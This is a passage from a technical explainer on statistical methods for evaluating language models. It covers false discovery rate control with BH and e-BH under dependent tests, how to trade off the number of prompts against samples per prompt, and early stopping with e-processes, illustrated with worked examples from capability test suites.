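"Plausibly" here means that the tests probably satisfy PRDS, the form of positive dependence under which BH is proven to control the false discovery rate, but nobody can confirm this from the design alone.

### Why positive dependence protects BH

A spurious flag raises the FDP most when there are few other flags. Under PRDS, a small p-value for an absent capability tends to come with small p-values elsewhere, so errors tend to occur in runs with many flags, where each error raises the FDP less. Under negative dependence, an error is more likely to be the only flag, which makes the FDP 1.

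*Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (Roquain, 2010) gives a simple check for PRDS in one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. PRDS holds if the test statistics are jointly normal and no two have a negative covariance. Average scores over 50 prompts are roughly normal unless success is very rare or nearly certain, and an evaluator can estimate their correlations from the prompt-by-prompt scores. But with 50 prompts, each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, and 40 tests form 780 pairs, so some correlations will look negative by chance.

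PRDS also holds exactly in a simple model of shared prompts. The model assumes that a single number describes how easy a draw of prompts is, that each capability's success rate never falls as that number increases, and that the tests are independent once that number is fixed. A high count on one test is then evidence of an easy draw, which makes high counts on the other tests more likely. Real prompts differ in more than one way, so this model is stronger support for PRDS when the capabilities are similar than when they mix chemistry and programming.

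#### One baseline

Write Xⱼ for the score of model j and X₀ for the baseline's score. The test of model j uses the difference Xⱼ − X₀. On a fixed list with fresh responses, the covariance between any two of these differences is

Cov(Xᵢ − X₀, Xⱼ − X₀) = Var(X₀),

which is never negative. If all the scores are equally variable, the correlation is 1/2. One-sided tests of whether each model beats the baseline therefore satisfy Roquain's condition, to the extent that the scores are normal. Two-sided tests, which look for any difference, are not covered, because non-negative covariances no longer guarantee PRDS.

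The population claim is less certain. Suppose one model is especially good at chemistry, another is especially good at programming, and the baseline is equally good at both. A draw with extra chemistry tasks will make the first model look better against the baseline and the second look worse. Difficulty that affects all the models equally cancels out of the two differences, but they can still have a negative covariance because the models have different strengths.

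#### All pairs

Comparisons of all pairs of models do not satisfy PRDS on a fixed list. Suppose models A and B are equally good and model C is worse. A can falsely appear to beat B when luck raises A's score or lowers B's. But luck that lowers B's score also shrinks B's lead over C. Strong evidence for the false difference therefore tends to come with weaker evidence for a real one, which is the opposite of what PRDS requires. The same holds for two-sided tests, because a spurious difference in either direction shrinks one of the two leads over C.

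Reversing the direction of some comparisons does not eliminate negative correlations. With three equally variable models, the difference A − B has correlation −1/2 with B − C, and A − C has correlation 1/2 with each of them. Reversing one difference changes the sign of two of these correlations, so at least one is always negative.

PRDS is sufficient but not necessary for BH to control the FDR. When PRDS fails, the proof no longer applies, but the FDR may still be below the limit.

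### How bad BH can get

An example with two tests shows exactly how dependence raises BH's error rate. Suppose the model has neither of the capabilities being tested and the FDR limit is 10%. BH flags something if either p-value is at most 0.05, or if both are at most 0.10. If the tests are independent, BH flags something in exactly 10% of runs.

Now suppose that whenever one of the two p-values is at most 0.05, the other is above 0.10, and whenever one is between 0.05 and 0.10, so is the other. Each p-value on its own is still valid. BH flags the first capability alone in 5% of runs, the second alone in 5%, and both together in another 5%. The FDR is therefore 15%, or 10% × (1 + 1/2).

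The same construction works for 40 tests. In 10% of runs, one p-value falls at or below 0.0025, the cutoff for a single flag. In another 5%, exactly two fall between 0.0025 and 0.005, which is just low enough for two flags. In another 3.3%, three fall just below the cutoff for three, and so on. The total is

10% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/40) = 10% × 4.28 = 43%.

If the tests can depend on each other in any way, a nominal limit of 10% therefore guarantees only that the false discovery rate is at most 43%. The worst case is a model with none of the capabilities. The multiplier grows with the number of tests. Comparing every pair of 20 models takes 190 tests, which gives a multiplier of 5.83.

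Ordinary negative dependence does not produce errors on this scale. In the two-test example, if the p-values were never both at or below 0.10 in the same run, the FDR would be exactly 10%. The excess comes from p-values that tend not to be very small in the same run but do tend to be slightly larger in the same run, and it is hard to think of a set of prompts that would cause this. Roquain calls such dependence quite unrealistic and cites simulations in which BH still controlled the FDR well under more realistic forms. BY, which divides every cutoff by the same multiplier, is therefore usually much stricter than it needs to be.

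Nobody can prove a lower worst case for BH without an assumption about dependence, because the construction above reaches the bound. Closed BY, from 2025, recovers much of the sensitivity that BY loses, and closed BH, from 2026, can replace PRDS with a weaker condition. That condition concerns an expected value that evaluators can't observe, so they still have to argue why their tests should meet it.

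### A simulation on evaluation data

The most relevant test of BH on shared prompts is in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduced the evalstats software package. The paper compared every pair in groups of 3, 5, 10 or 20 models or prompts evaluated on the same items, the case where PRDS fails. It simulated pass-or-fail scores, continuous scores from 0 to 1, and ratings from 1 to 5, with between 15 and 1,000 items. It tried 11 strategies, including no correction, at a nominal level of 5%, with 500 simulated datasets for each combination of settings. The paper then repeated this with real pass-or-fail results from published benchmarks, using three or five models and 10 to 100 items.

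The table gives the results for four of the corrections. Each cell lists the FWER, then the power, which is how often the correction showed that the best model differed from every other. Shaffer's procedure is a version of Bonferroni that uses logical links between comparisons, such as the fact that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Romano-Wolf estimates how the tests depend on one another by repeatedly resampling the data.

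| Correction | Pass-or-fail | Continuous | Ratings | Real pass-or-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3%, 21.0% | 3.1%, 39.3% | 2.9%, 38.2% | 2.0%, 12.0% |
| Shaffer | 2.3%, 22.8% | 3.1%, 41.6% | 2.9%, 40.5% | 2.0%, 15.1% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5%, 22.8% | 4.0%, 41.5% | 4.3%, 40.5% | 4.2%, 14.3% |
| BH | 2.5%, 26.0% | 3.5%, 45.5% | 3.2%, 44.4% | 2.1%, 15.3% |

BH had the highest power in all four columns, and its error rate stayed below 5%. The error rate was lower with more models, falling from 4.4% with 3 models to 2.6% with 20 on continuous scores. The worst-case bound for 20 models at the 5% level is 29%.

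The error rates appear to come from simulations in which no two models truly differed. Bonferroni and Holm, a stepwise version of Bonferroni, had identical error rates throughout, as happens when every null hypothesis is true. The FDR then equals the FWER, so the table also shows that BH controlled the FDR. But it provides no evidence about mixed cases, such as two equal models and a worse one, where a false finding can appear beside real ones. The authors recommend Shaffer or Romano-Wolf because they want to control the FWER, which BH does not do once some models differ. They didn't test BY or e-BH.

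These results make BH a reasonable choice for comparing models when a wrong flag does little harm. An evaluator may prefer a guarantee that does not depend on simulations when a flag could lead to restrictions on a model.

### What e-BH requires instead

Wang and Ramdas proved that e-BH keeps its guarantee under any dependence if each e-value is valid by itself. This covers every row of the first table, including competing capabilities and comparisons of all pairs. The evaluator can check 40 e-values one at a time instead of working out how 780 pairs of tests are related.

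Shared prompts can still make an individual e-value invalid. For a population claim, several samples on one prompt have to count as a single bet, as explained earlier. The evaluator also must not use one test's results to set the bets in another test on the same prompts. Suppose a model solves a tenth of the tasks in a population, and solves the same tasks when tested for either of two capabilities. Both population rates are exactly 0.10, so both nulls are true. The evaluator looks at the first test and bets on the second only if the first had at least ten successes in 50. Otherwise the second e-value stays at 1. With the likelihood-ratio bet used earlier, the second e-value then averages about 1.9, above the limit of 1 for a valid e-value under the null, because the evaluator already knew from the first test how many of the sampled tasks the model would solve.

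E-values for comparing two models are also easy to build. For each prompt, let D be model A's score minus model B's score, which lies between −1 and 1. The evaluator multiplies the stake by

1 + L × D, with L between 0 and 1.

If A is no better than B in the population, D averages at most 0, so the expected factor is at most 1. With L at 0.5 and pass-or-fail scores, each prompt that only A solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each prompt that only B solves halves it. Prompts that both or neither solve leave it unchanged. To test whether the models differ in either direction, the evaluator can average the e-values for the two directions.

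This guarantee requires a lot of evidence when there are many pairs. With 190 one-sided comparisons and an FDR limit of 10%, flagging ten comparisons requires each to have an e-value of at least 190, which takes 13 wins without a loss at this bet size. Flagging only one requires an e-value of at least 1,900, or 19 wins without a loss.

### A controlled rate with disastrous runs

An FDR limit holds on average, but an evaluator gets only one run. Suppose a suite has 40 capabilities, of which the model has 8, and the FDR limit is 10%. The 8 real capabilities always have e-values of at least 50. The 32 absent ones all have e-values of 10 in the same tenth of runs and 0 in the rest. Each of these 32 e-values averages exactly 1, so all are valid.

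In nine runs out of ten, e-BH flags only the 8 real capabilities, since each has an e-value of at least 400/8 = 50. In the tenth run, all 40 e-values reach 400/40 = 10, so e-BH flags everything, and 32 of the 40 flags are spurious. The FDR is 0.1 × 32/40 = 8%, consistent with the theorem. But the list from the tenth run is 80% wrong, and a reader can't tell this from the list itself.

These e-values are artificial, but sharing prompts can have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of the tasks in a population closely resemble published examples, and on all 32 tests of capabilities the model lacks, it solves all of those tasks and no others. Each of the 32 population rates is exactly 0.10, so all 32 nulls are true. The evaluator draws 50 tasks, computes exact p-values and runs BH with a limit of 10%. The p-values for the 8 real capabilities are tiny. The table compares drawing separate tasks for each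 capability with using one draw for all.

| | Separate tasks for each test | Same 50 tasks for all tests |
|---|---|---|
| FDR | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Chance of any spurious flag | 32% | 5.8% |
| Chance that at least half the flags are spurious | Less than one in a million | 5.8% |

With separate tasks, about a third of evaluations have spurious flags, usually only one or two. With shared tasks, all 32 absent capabilities have the same count, so BH flags either all of them or none. It flags all of them when the draw includes nine or more familiar tasks, which happens in about one evaluation in 17. The p-values in this example satisfy PRDS, so BH's guarantee applies, and the FDR is slightly lower than with separate tasks. Unboosted e-BH with the likelihood-ratio bet requires more evidence, so it would flag all 32 only if the draw included 12 familiar tasks, which happens about once in 310 evaluations.

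### Why dependence spreads the results

If m absent capabilities each have the same chance of being flagged, the average number of spurious flags does not depend on how the tests are related. The variation does. If the correlation between any two of these flags is r, the standard deviation of the number of spurious flags is

√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

times what it would be for independent tests. Suppose 20 models are no better than a baseline and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level. The average is one spurious flag either way. Sharing the baseline gives the test statistics a correlation of 1/2, which makes the correlation between flags about 0.20, so the standard deviation is 2.2 times as large. More evaluations will have no spurious flags, and more will have five or six.

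Mei, Yu and Jiang (2022), in *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion*, worked out the effect on the FDP itself for a large number of two-sided tests with normal statistics and a fixed cutoff. They assumed weak dependence, meaning that most pairs of tests are nearly unrelated. The FDP then settles around the same average as for independent tests, but its variance is almost always larger. Their formula splits the extra variance into three parts:

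- **Two absent effects.** Their flags are positively correlated whatever the sign of the correlation between the test statistics, because a two-sided test counts extreme results in both directions. Errors therefore tend to occur together.
- **One absent and one real effect.** Their flags are negatively correlated if the real effect is strong enough. A run with more spurious flags then tends to have fewer true ones, which raises the FDP further.
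- **Two real effects.** Their flags are usually positively correlated, so true flags also tend to be missed together.

Mei and colleagues recommend reporting an estimate of the FDP's variance along with its average. Their formula is derived for a very large number of tests, so it is only a rough guide for a suite of 40.

Adding capabilities to a suite does not necessarily make the FDP more predictable. If the tests are independent, the FDP settles around its average as their number grows. But Roquain describes how, when the test statistics are normal and all have the same fixed positive correlation, the FDP keeps varying however many tests there are. Testing a hundred capabilities on the same draw of prompts still leaves the results exposed to the luck of that draw. The FDP also settles more slowly when real effects are rare, as they may well be in a suite for dangerous capabilities.

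### Limiting the spurious share in a single run

An evaluator may want a stronger guarantee, such as a probability of at most 5% that more than 20% of the flags are spurious. Any FDR procedure can provide this if its limit is strict enough. The FDP is never negative, so if it exceeded 20% in more than 5% of runs, its average would be above 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. Lowering e-BH's FDR limit from 10% to 1% therefore provides the guarantee under any dependence between tests, but makes every cutoff ten times as high.

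Roquain covers two procedures designed for this promise. Both go through the p-values from smallest to largest and stop at the first one that misses its cutoff. In the first, which extends work by Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano, the cutoff for the j-th smallest p-value among K tests is

δ × (⌊γj⌋ + 1) / (K − j + ⌊γ(j − 1)⌋ + 1),

where γ is the tolerated share, δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Absent capabilities can depend on one another in any way, but their p-values must be independent of those for the real capabilities. Tests that share a random draw of prompts generally don't meet this condition. The second procedure, which Roquain introduced, replaces the formula with exact binomial calculations. Its cutoffs are more generous, but it requires the absent capabilities' p-values to be independent of one another as well.

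An evaluator can also take the simpler option of limiting the number of spurious flags instead of their share. If each of 40 capabilities is tested at significance level 0.00375, the expected number of spurious flags is at most 0.15, so the chance of three or more is at most 0.15/3 = 5%. Both bounds hold under any dependence between the tests.

The next table shows how strict each option is for tests with 50 independent responses, a threshold of 0.10, γ = 20% and δ = 5%. The last four columns give the number of successes the weakest flagged capability needs when there are 1, 4, 8 or 16 flags in total.

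| Procedure | Promise | Dependence allowed | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BH at 10% | FDR only | Independence or PRDS | 13 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| e-BH at 10% | FDR only | Any | 14 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Roquain's binomial procedure | Share above 20% in at most 5% of runs | Independence | 13 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Lehmann-Romano, extended | Same | Absent independent of real | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
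| e-BH at 1% | Same | Any | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | Any spurious flag in at most 5% of runs | Any | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Each test at 0.00375 | Three or more spurious flags in at most 5% of runs | Any | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Bonferroni does surprisingly well when there are few flags. With four or fewer, a single spurious flag makes up more than 20% of the list, so keeping the share of spurious flags below that limit means allowing none. The specialized procedures become more lenient than Bonferroni only when there are more flags. Bonferroni is therefore the best way to get a guarantee about a single run if an evaluator has exact p-values for about 40 tests on shared prompts and expects only a few flags. Testing each capability at 0.00375 is a good alternative if the evaluator can tolerate two spurious flags. In most cases, a capability needs one or two more successes to be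 flagged than it would under BH, and needing two more can more than halve the chance of detecting a capability with a true rate of 0.20.

#### A bound calculated from e-values

An evaluator who has run e-BH can use the same e-values to bound the number of spurious flags. The average e-value of all the absent capabilities has an expected value of at most 1, so it reaches 20 in at most 5% of runs. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that no group with an average e-value of 20 or more is the exact set of absent capabilities. The number of spurious flags is then at most the largest number of flagged capabilities in any remaining group. This bound holds however the tests depend on one another, and for every possible list of flags at once, so the evaluator can choose the list after seeing the results.

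In the earlier example, e-BH flagged seven capabilities, with e-values of 900, 400, 150, 110, 90, 70 and 60. The eighth e-value was 20 and the other 32 were close to zero. Suppose the five weakest flags are spurious and every unflagged capability is absent. The average e-value in this group of 38 is 500/38 = 13, which is below the 20 needed to rule it out with 95% confidence. Adding the flag with an e-value of 400 raises the average to 900/39 = 23, so the larger group can be ruled out. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that at least two of the seven flags are real, but not that three are. The same seven flags satisfy an FDR limit of 10%, which is a much weaker guarantee because it limits the average share of false flags across runs, not the number in this run.

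Certifying a useful list requires considerably larger e-values. Suppose eight flags have equal e-values and the other 32 e-values are close to zero. To be 95% confident that at most one flag is spurious, the evaluator needs e-values of 340, compared with 50 for e-BH with an FDR limit of 10%. With the likelihood-ratio bet and 50 responses, that takes only one more success, 14 instead of 13, because each success nearly quadruples the e-value.

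#### Estimating the luck of a particular run

*Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to measure how shared luck has affected the results of a particular run. It begins with an ideal case in which the evaluator knows how the scores for absent capabilities are distributed in that run, but not which capabilities are absent. If an easy draw of prompts has raised all of those scores, the evaluator can see this in the distribution and raise the cutoff to match. The paper proves that the FDP in that run then stays within the limit under any dependence between the tests, and that no looser cutoff could produce more flags without exceeding the limit.

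In practice, the evaluator has to estimate this distribution from a mixture of absent and real capabilities. Zheng and colleagues do this by splitting the data to get at least three separate statistics for each hypothesis. In their simulations, the method controlled the FDP more accurately than existing ones in most settings, including under strong dependence that caused methods that explicitly model dependence to fail. But its guarantee applies only as the number of hypotheses grows large, and the method is meant for problems with hundreds or thousands of tests. A few dozen absent capabilities are too few to estimate the distribution well.

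For a suite of 40 capabilities, changing the design is more practical. Drawing 50 new prompts for each capability would remove the dependence between tests but require 2,000 prompts. A compromise is to divide the capabilities into eight groups of five and draw 50 prompts for each group, for a total of 400. An unlucky draw can then distort the results for at most five capabilities instead of all 40.

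## Deciding how many prompts and samples to run

An evaluator who can collect 500 responses for one capability could draw one response to each of 500 prompts, or ten to each of 50. For a claim about the whole population of prompts, using 500 prompts gives a much more precise estimate. The gain in precision depends on how widely the model's success rate varies from prompt to prompt.

### Prompt variance and sampling variance

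Suppose the evaluator draws n prompts at random and takes m independent samples on each. If r is the model's success rate on a prompt, the variance of the measured average is

(V + W/m) / n,

where V is the variance of r between prompts and W is the average of r(1 − r), the variance of a single pass-or-fail response to a given prompt. Extra samples shrink only the W part, while extra prompts shrink both.

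For example, suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on half the prompts in a population and never on the rest. Its average rate is 0.30, V is 0.09, and W is half of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.12. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.045 |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
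| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.020 |

Collecting 450 extra responses to the same 50 prompts cuts the standard error by 30%, while collecting them on new prompts cuts it by 68%. Even unlimited responses to the 50 prompts give an estimate no more precise than one response to each of 117 prompts.

A small pilot with two samples per prompt is enough to estimate V and W. W is half the share of prompts on which the two samples disagree. In the example, they disagree on 24% of prompts, so W is 0.12. For pass-or-fail scores, V + W equals the average pass rate times one minus that rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so V is 0.09. One sample per prompt isn't enough to separate V from W.

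Extra samples often help less on real benchmarks than in this example. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition on their programming problems would narrow the confidence interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model, compared with 35% in the example. Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge. His method therefore runs every available question first, then adds rewordings of the prompt.

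The balance also depends on what the evaluator scores. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten wordings of the request and 100 samples of each. Sampling accounted for 10.6% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but 33.7% of the variance in how many ideas a response contained. The prompts were all rewordings of one task, so the study doesn't show how much results would vary between tasks.

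### New prompts from old templates

Evaluators often stretch a small set of prompts by changing names, numbers or other details. The variants are not independent draws from the population, so they add less information than their number suggests. If each source supplies v prompts and the correlation between results from the same source is ρ, the variance is larger than for unrelated prompts by a factor of about

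1 + (v − 1)ρ.

Qiu (2026) measured this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using school mathematics problems generated from templates. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points on 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on ten variants from each of ten templates. The estimated correlation was 0.74, so by the formula the 100 variants gave about as much information as 13 unrelated problems. An evaluator making a population claim should place one bet per template, for the same reason that several samples on one prompt count as a single bet.

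The correlation was much lower, about 0.04, for software tasks from the same code repository, and 40 tasks from two repositories were worth about 26 drawn at random. Qiu also found that an evaluator can plan from earlier models' results. The results of ten randomly chosen systems predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. The prediction had to account for how the evaluator drew the tasks. On the mathematics problems, the simple formula underestimated the loss by 13% to 21%, because drawing a large part of a limited pool of templates makes scores vary less than the formula assumes.

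### When extra samples are worth more

For a fixed-list claim, the choice of prompts adds no error, and the variance is W/(nm). In the example, going from one to ten samples on each of the 50 listed prompts reduces the standard error from 0.049 to 0.015. But the evaluator has to run the whole list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that running a random half of a benchmark restores half of the prompt variance.

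Extra samples are also worthwhile when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs c times as much as generating and grading a response, the most precise plan for a given budget uses about

m = √(c × W/V)

samples per prompt. Suppose experts charge $200 to write a prompt and each graded response costs $2. In the example, the formula gives 11.5 samples. A budget of $11,000 buys 54 prompts with one sample each, for a standard error of 0.062, or 49 prompts with 12 samples each, for 0.045. Giving up five prompts is clearly worth it.

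Zhou and colleagues, who give this formula, estimated that sampling each of their programming problems more than once is worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a response. Five samples per problem is best when a problem costs about 88 times as much as a response. Even if problems cost ten times that, the interval from five samples is only 1.3% wider than the narrowest possible one.

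#### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Comparing models on the same prompts removes much of the prompt variance, because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Suppose one model succeeds on 60% of responses to half the prompts, a second succeeds on 70% of responses to the same half, and neither ever solves the rest. The difference between their success rates is 0.1 on half the prompts and zero on the others, so its variance between prompts is only 0.0025, while the sampling variances of the two models add up to 0.225.

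| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Different sets of 50 prompts, 10 samples each | 0.069 |
| Same 50 prompts, 1 sample each | 0.067 |
| Same 50 prompts, 10 samples each | 0.022 |
| Same 500 prompts, 1 sample each | 0.021 |

Ten samples per prompt are now almost as good as ten times as many prompts.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested how common this is, using millions of scored answers and more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. To separate them, Wang measures how much each model's answers vary on a fixed question, averages this over questions, and subtracts this average's contribution from the variation between questions. Without the subtraction, estimates of data noise on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 were off by about 70% with five samples per question, even with 2,000 questions.

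In paired comparisons, noise from sampling a model's answers (prediction noise) was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions (data noise). On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. In one comparison of two training runs on software tasks, it was about a sixth, so averaging 36 samples per task would let an evaluator detect differences about a quarter as large as with one sample per task.

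On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models might each solve about half the problems. With separate question sets and one sample per question, their scores have to differ by 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging many samples reduces this threshold to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

These results are consistent with those of Zhou and colleagues, who measured each model's score at a temperature of 0.3, whereas Wang measured differences between models, mostly at higher temperatures. On a benchmark of short programs, Wang found that most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. An evaluator who tests 40 capabilities against fixed thresholds should therefore favor new prompts, and one who compares a new model with its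 predecessor should often favor more samples.

Latif and colleagues compared versions of a model on 200 harmful requests. With one response per request, one version gave unsafe responses 3.0 points more often than the original in one run and 5.5 points less often in another run with the same settings. They switched to eight responses per request for their main analysis.

### How many prompts a flag takes

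The number of prompts an evaluator needs to flag a capability depends on how much evidence the flagging rule requires, so it can't be worked out from the standard error alone. For e-BH with 40 tests and an FDR limit of 10%, flagging only one capability requires an e-value of at least 400, while flagging eight together requires at least 50 for each.

Suppose the null is a success rate of at most 0.10 and the evaluator draws one response per prompt. With the likelihood-ratio bet used earlier and a true rate of 0.3, the logarithm of the e-value grows by an average of

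0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln 0.778 = 0.154 per prompt.

Since ln 400 is 5.99, flagging only one evaluation takes about 5.99/0.154 = 39 prompts. At a true rate of 0.2, even a bet designed for that rate increases log wealth by an average of only 0.044 per prompt.

With these numbers of prompts, the e-value reaches its threshold only about half the time. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of reaching it (80% power).

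| True rate | Total flags | e-value needed | Prompts at average growth | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 400 | 39 | 65 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 50 | 88 | 170 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 400 | 135 | 230 |

In a suite of dangerous capabilities, the evaluator should plan for only one capability being flagged, because the lower threshold applies only if seven others also produce strong evidence. If BH's assumptions hold, using exact p-values reduces the number of prompts from 65 to about 50. Stopping early can also lower the average number, as the next section explains.

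Guessing the true rate wrongly can greatly increase the number of prompts needed. If the true rate is 0.2 but the evaluator designs the bet for 0.3, a lone flag takes about 320 prompts at the e-value's average growth rate, compared with 135 for a bet designed for 0.2. Averaging the e-values from the two bets avoids most of this increase. The average is always at least half of the larger e-value, so the larger one needs to reach 800 at most. That takes about 151 prompts at a true rate of 0.2, or 44 at 0.3.

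Doubling the suite to 80 capabilities also raises the threshold for a lone flag to 800, which requires only about five more prompts per capability at a true rate of 0.3. Writing prompts for the 40 new capabilities takes far more work than writing the extra prompts for the stricter threshold.

Running more samples on each prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed, but only if the extra samples add information that earlier ones didn't. The next table compares three models with an average success rate of 0.3 each and lists the option likely to work best for each one.

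| Success rates across prompts | Prompts for a lone flag, 1 sample each | Prompts for a lone flag, 10 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on every prompt | 39 | 7 |
| 0.6 on half, 0 on the rest | 39 | 21 |
| 1 on 30%, 0 on the rest | 39 | 39 |

These figures are for population claims at average growth. For a fixed-list claim, every response counts toward the total, so three samples on each of 50 listed prompts give 150 responses, more than the 135 needed at a true rate of 0.2.

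Other calculations similarly show that correction requires more data or makes real effects harder to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number of items by about 2.1. *Jet-QSparse* (2026), which checks whether a faster way of running models lowers their scores, considers an effect that a single test would detect 80% of the time. To be the only effect detected among 120 tests, it would need a p-value of at most 0.00083, which has about a 29% chance of happening. Madras and colleagues measured the loss of discoveries directly in their search for behavior patterns. For the same number of queries, adding e-BH reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

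### When no result can produce a flag

Some tests can't produce a flag however well the model does. Suppose an evaluator compares a new model's laboratory plan with six plans from an older model that lacks the capability. If the new model is no better, its plan is equally likely to take any of the seven ranks, so coming first gives a p-value of 1/7, or 0.14. In general, if k of m reference results are at least as good as the new one, the p-value is

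(k + 1) / (m + 1).

With 40 tests and a false discovery rate limit of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure never flags a capability with a p-value above 0.10, even when it flags all 40. The smallest p-value a test can produce from n comparisons is 1/(n + 1), so six comparisons per test are too few to flag anything. To flag eight capabilities together, each needs a p-value of 0.02 or less, which takes at least 49 comparisons per test. Flagging only one requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which takes at least 399 comparisons.

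Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, cite guidelines that suggest about 10,000 reference draws per hypothesis for 1,000 hypotheses and an FDR limit of 5%. That is enough for BH to flag two hypotheses together, but flagging only one would take 19,999 draws per hypothesis.

Combining several prompts removes this barrier. For each new prompt, with six fresh reference plans, the evaluator can use an e-value of 7 if the new model comes first and zero otherwise. Multiplying the e-values from four first places in a row gives 7⁴ = 2,401, well above the 400 needed for a lone flag. But one failure reduces the product to zero, so a smaller bet that can survive a failure is usually wiser. Converting each p-value with the calibrator e = 0.5/√p is much weaker, since a first place gives only 1.32 and a lone flag takes 22 first places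 in a row.

Tests for absence have a similar limit. With 50 independent responses and a success-rate threshold of 0.10, zero successes give a p-value of 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.0052. BH's cutoff is 0.0025 for one flag and 0.005 for two, so BH can declare three or more capabilities absent but never just one or two. If the threshold is 0.01, zero successes in 50 responses give a p-value of 0.61. The evaluator would then need at least 230 responses per capability to declare anything absent, even if all 40 tests had no successes.

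In paired comparisons with one response per model, the smallest possible p-value depends on how many prompts the models disagree on, because the others don't favor either model. If they disagree on eight prompts and one model wins them all, the one-sided p-value is 1/2⁸ = 0.0039, which is too large for that comparison to be the only one flagged among 40 tests. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, BH at a nominal 5% level produced false findings in 4.1% of runs with 1,000 pass-or-fail items, but in only 0.3% with 15. Coarse p-values probably explain much of that drop, and they also make real differences harder to detect.

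Estimating p-values by resampling the data also limits how small they can be. Latif and colleagues used 5,000 resamples, which can't distinguish p-values below 0.0004. That is precise enough for a lone flag among 40 tests, but not among the 600 tests needed to compare six models on 40 capabilities, where the cutoff is 0.00017. Running more resamples would fix this with little extra computation, whereas overcoming a limit set by the number of prompts or reference responses requires new data. Before running a suite, an evaluator should therefore calculate the p-value or e-value that a perfect result would give and check that it would be enough for a lone flag.

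## Stopping early and retesting as new models arrive

An evaluator who has planned 100 prompts per capability may find after 40 that the answer looks clear. Stopping there would save money, and going past 100 might settle a close case, but an ordinary p-value's guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the amount of data in advance. An e-process, which is an e-value that the evaluator updates as responses arrive, keeps its guarantee in both cases. With many tests or a series of models, however, that guarantee depends on what information the evaluator uses to decide when to stop.

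### Why peeking breaks a p-value

Suppose a model's success rate is exactly 0.10, so the null is true, and the evaluator draws one response to each new prompt. A single exact test after 50 responses wrongly flags the capability 2.5% of the time. If the evaluator instead computes the p-value after every response and stops as soon as it is at most 0.05, the error rate rises to about 13%, even with a maximum of 50 responses. Two successes in the first three responses are enough for a flag. With no maximum, the p-value will eventually fall below 0.05.

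Checking a leaderboard repeatedly also raises the risk of reporting false differences between models. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions and checked the results 200 times along the way. Standard methods at a nominal 5% level reported at least one false difference in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single planned check, the same methods did so in less than 4% of runs.

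An e-process avoids this because of Ville's inequality. If the null is true,

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

This holds because an e-process, by definition, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever one stops. If one stopped the first time it reached 20, and the probability of reaching 20 were above 1/20, its expected value then would be above 1, which contradicts the definition. The likelihood-ratio bet from the earlier examples is an e-process when each prompt is a fresh draw, because the next factor averages at most 1 under the null whatever has happened so far.

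Stopping early can save many prompts. In the 40-capability suite, a plan that fixes the number of prompts in advance needs about 65 for an 80% chance of flagging a capability whose true success rate is 0.3 when no others are flagged. An evaluator who stops as soon as the e-value reaches the required 400 uses about 42 on average, although some runs take more than twice as many. The evaluator can also abandon a test whose e-value has fallen close to zero.

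### When one test's results stop another

The simplest rules for stopping a test use only that test's data, such as stopping when its e-value reaches 400. Evaluators often want rules that use data from across the suite. They might stop all the tests once e-BH flags three capabilities, or extend one biology test because a related one looks promising.

Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) showed in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that an e-process can be valid for every stopping rule that uses only its own data stream, yet fail for a rule that also uses other streams. In their example, one stream consists of fair coin tosses, and a gambler bets on heads. Each head multiplies the e-value by 1.5, and each tail halves it. A second stream shows the first stream's next toss in advance. After one toss, the evaluator looks at the second stream and continues for one more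 toss only if it will be heads.

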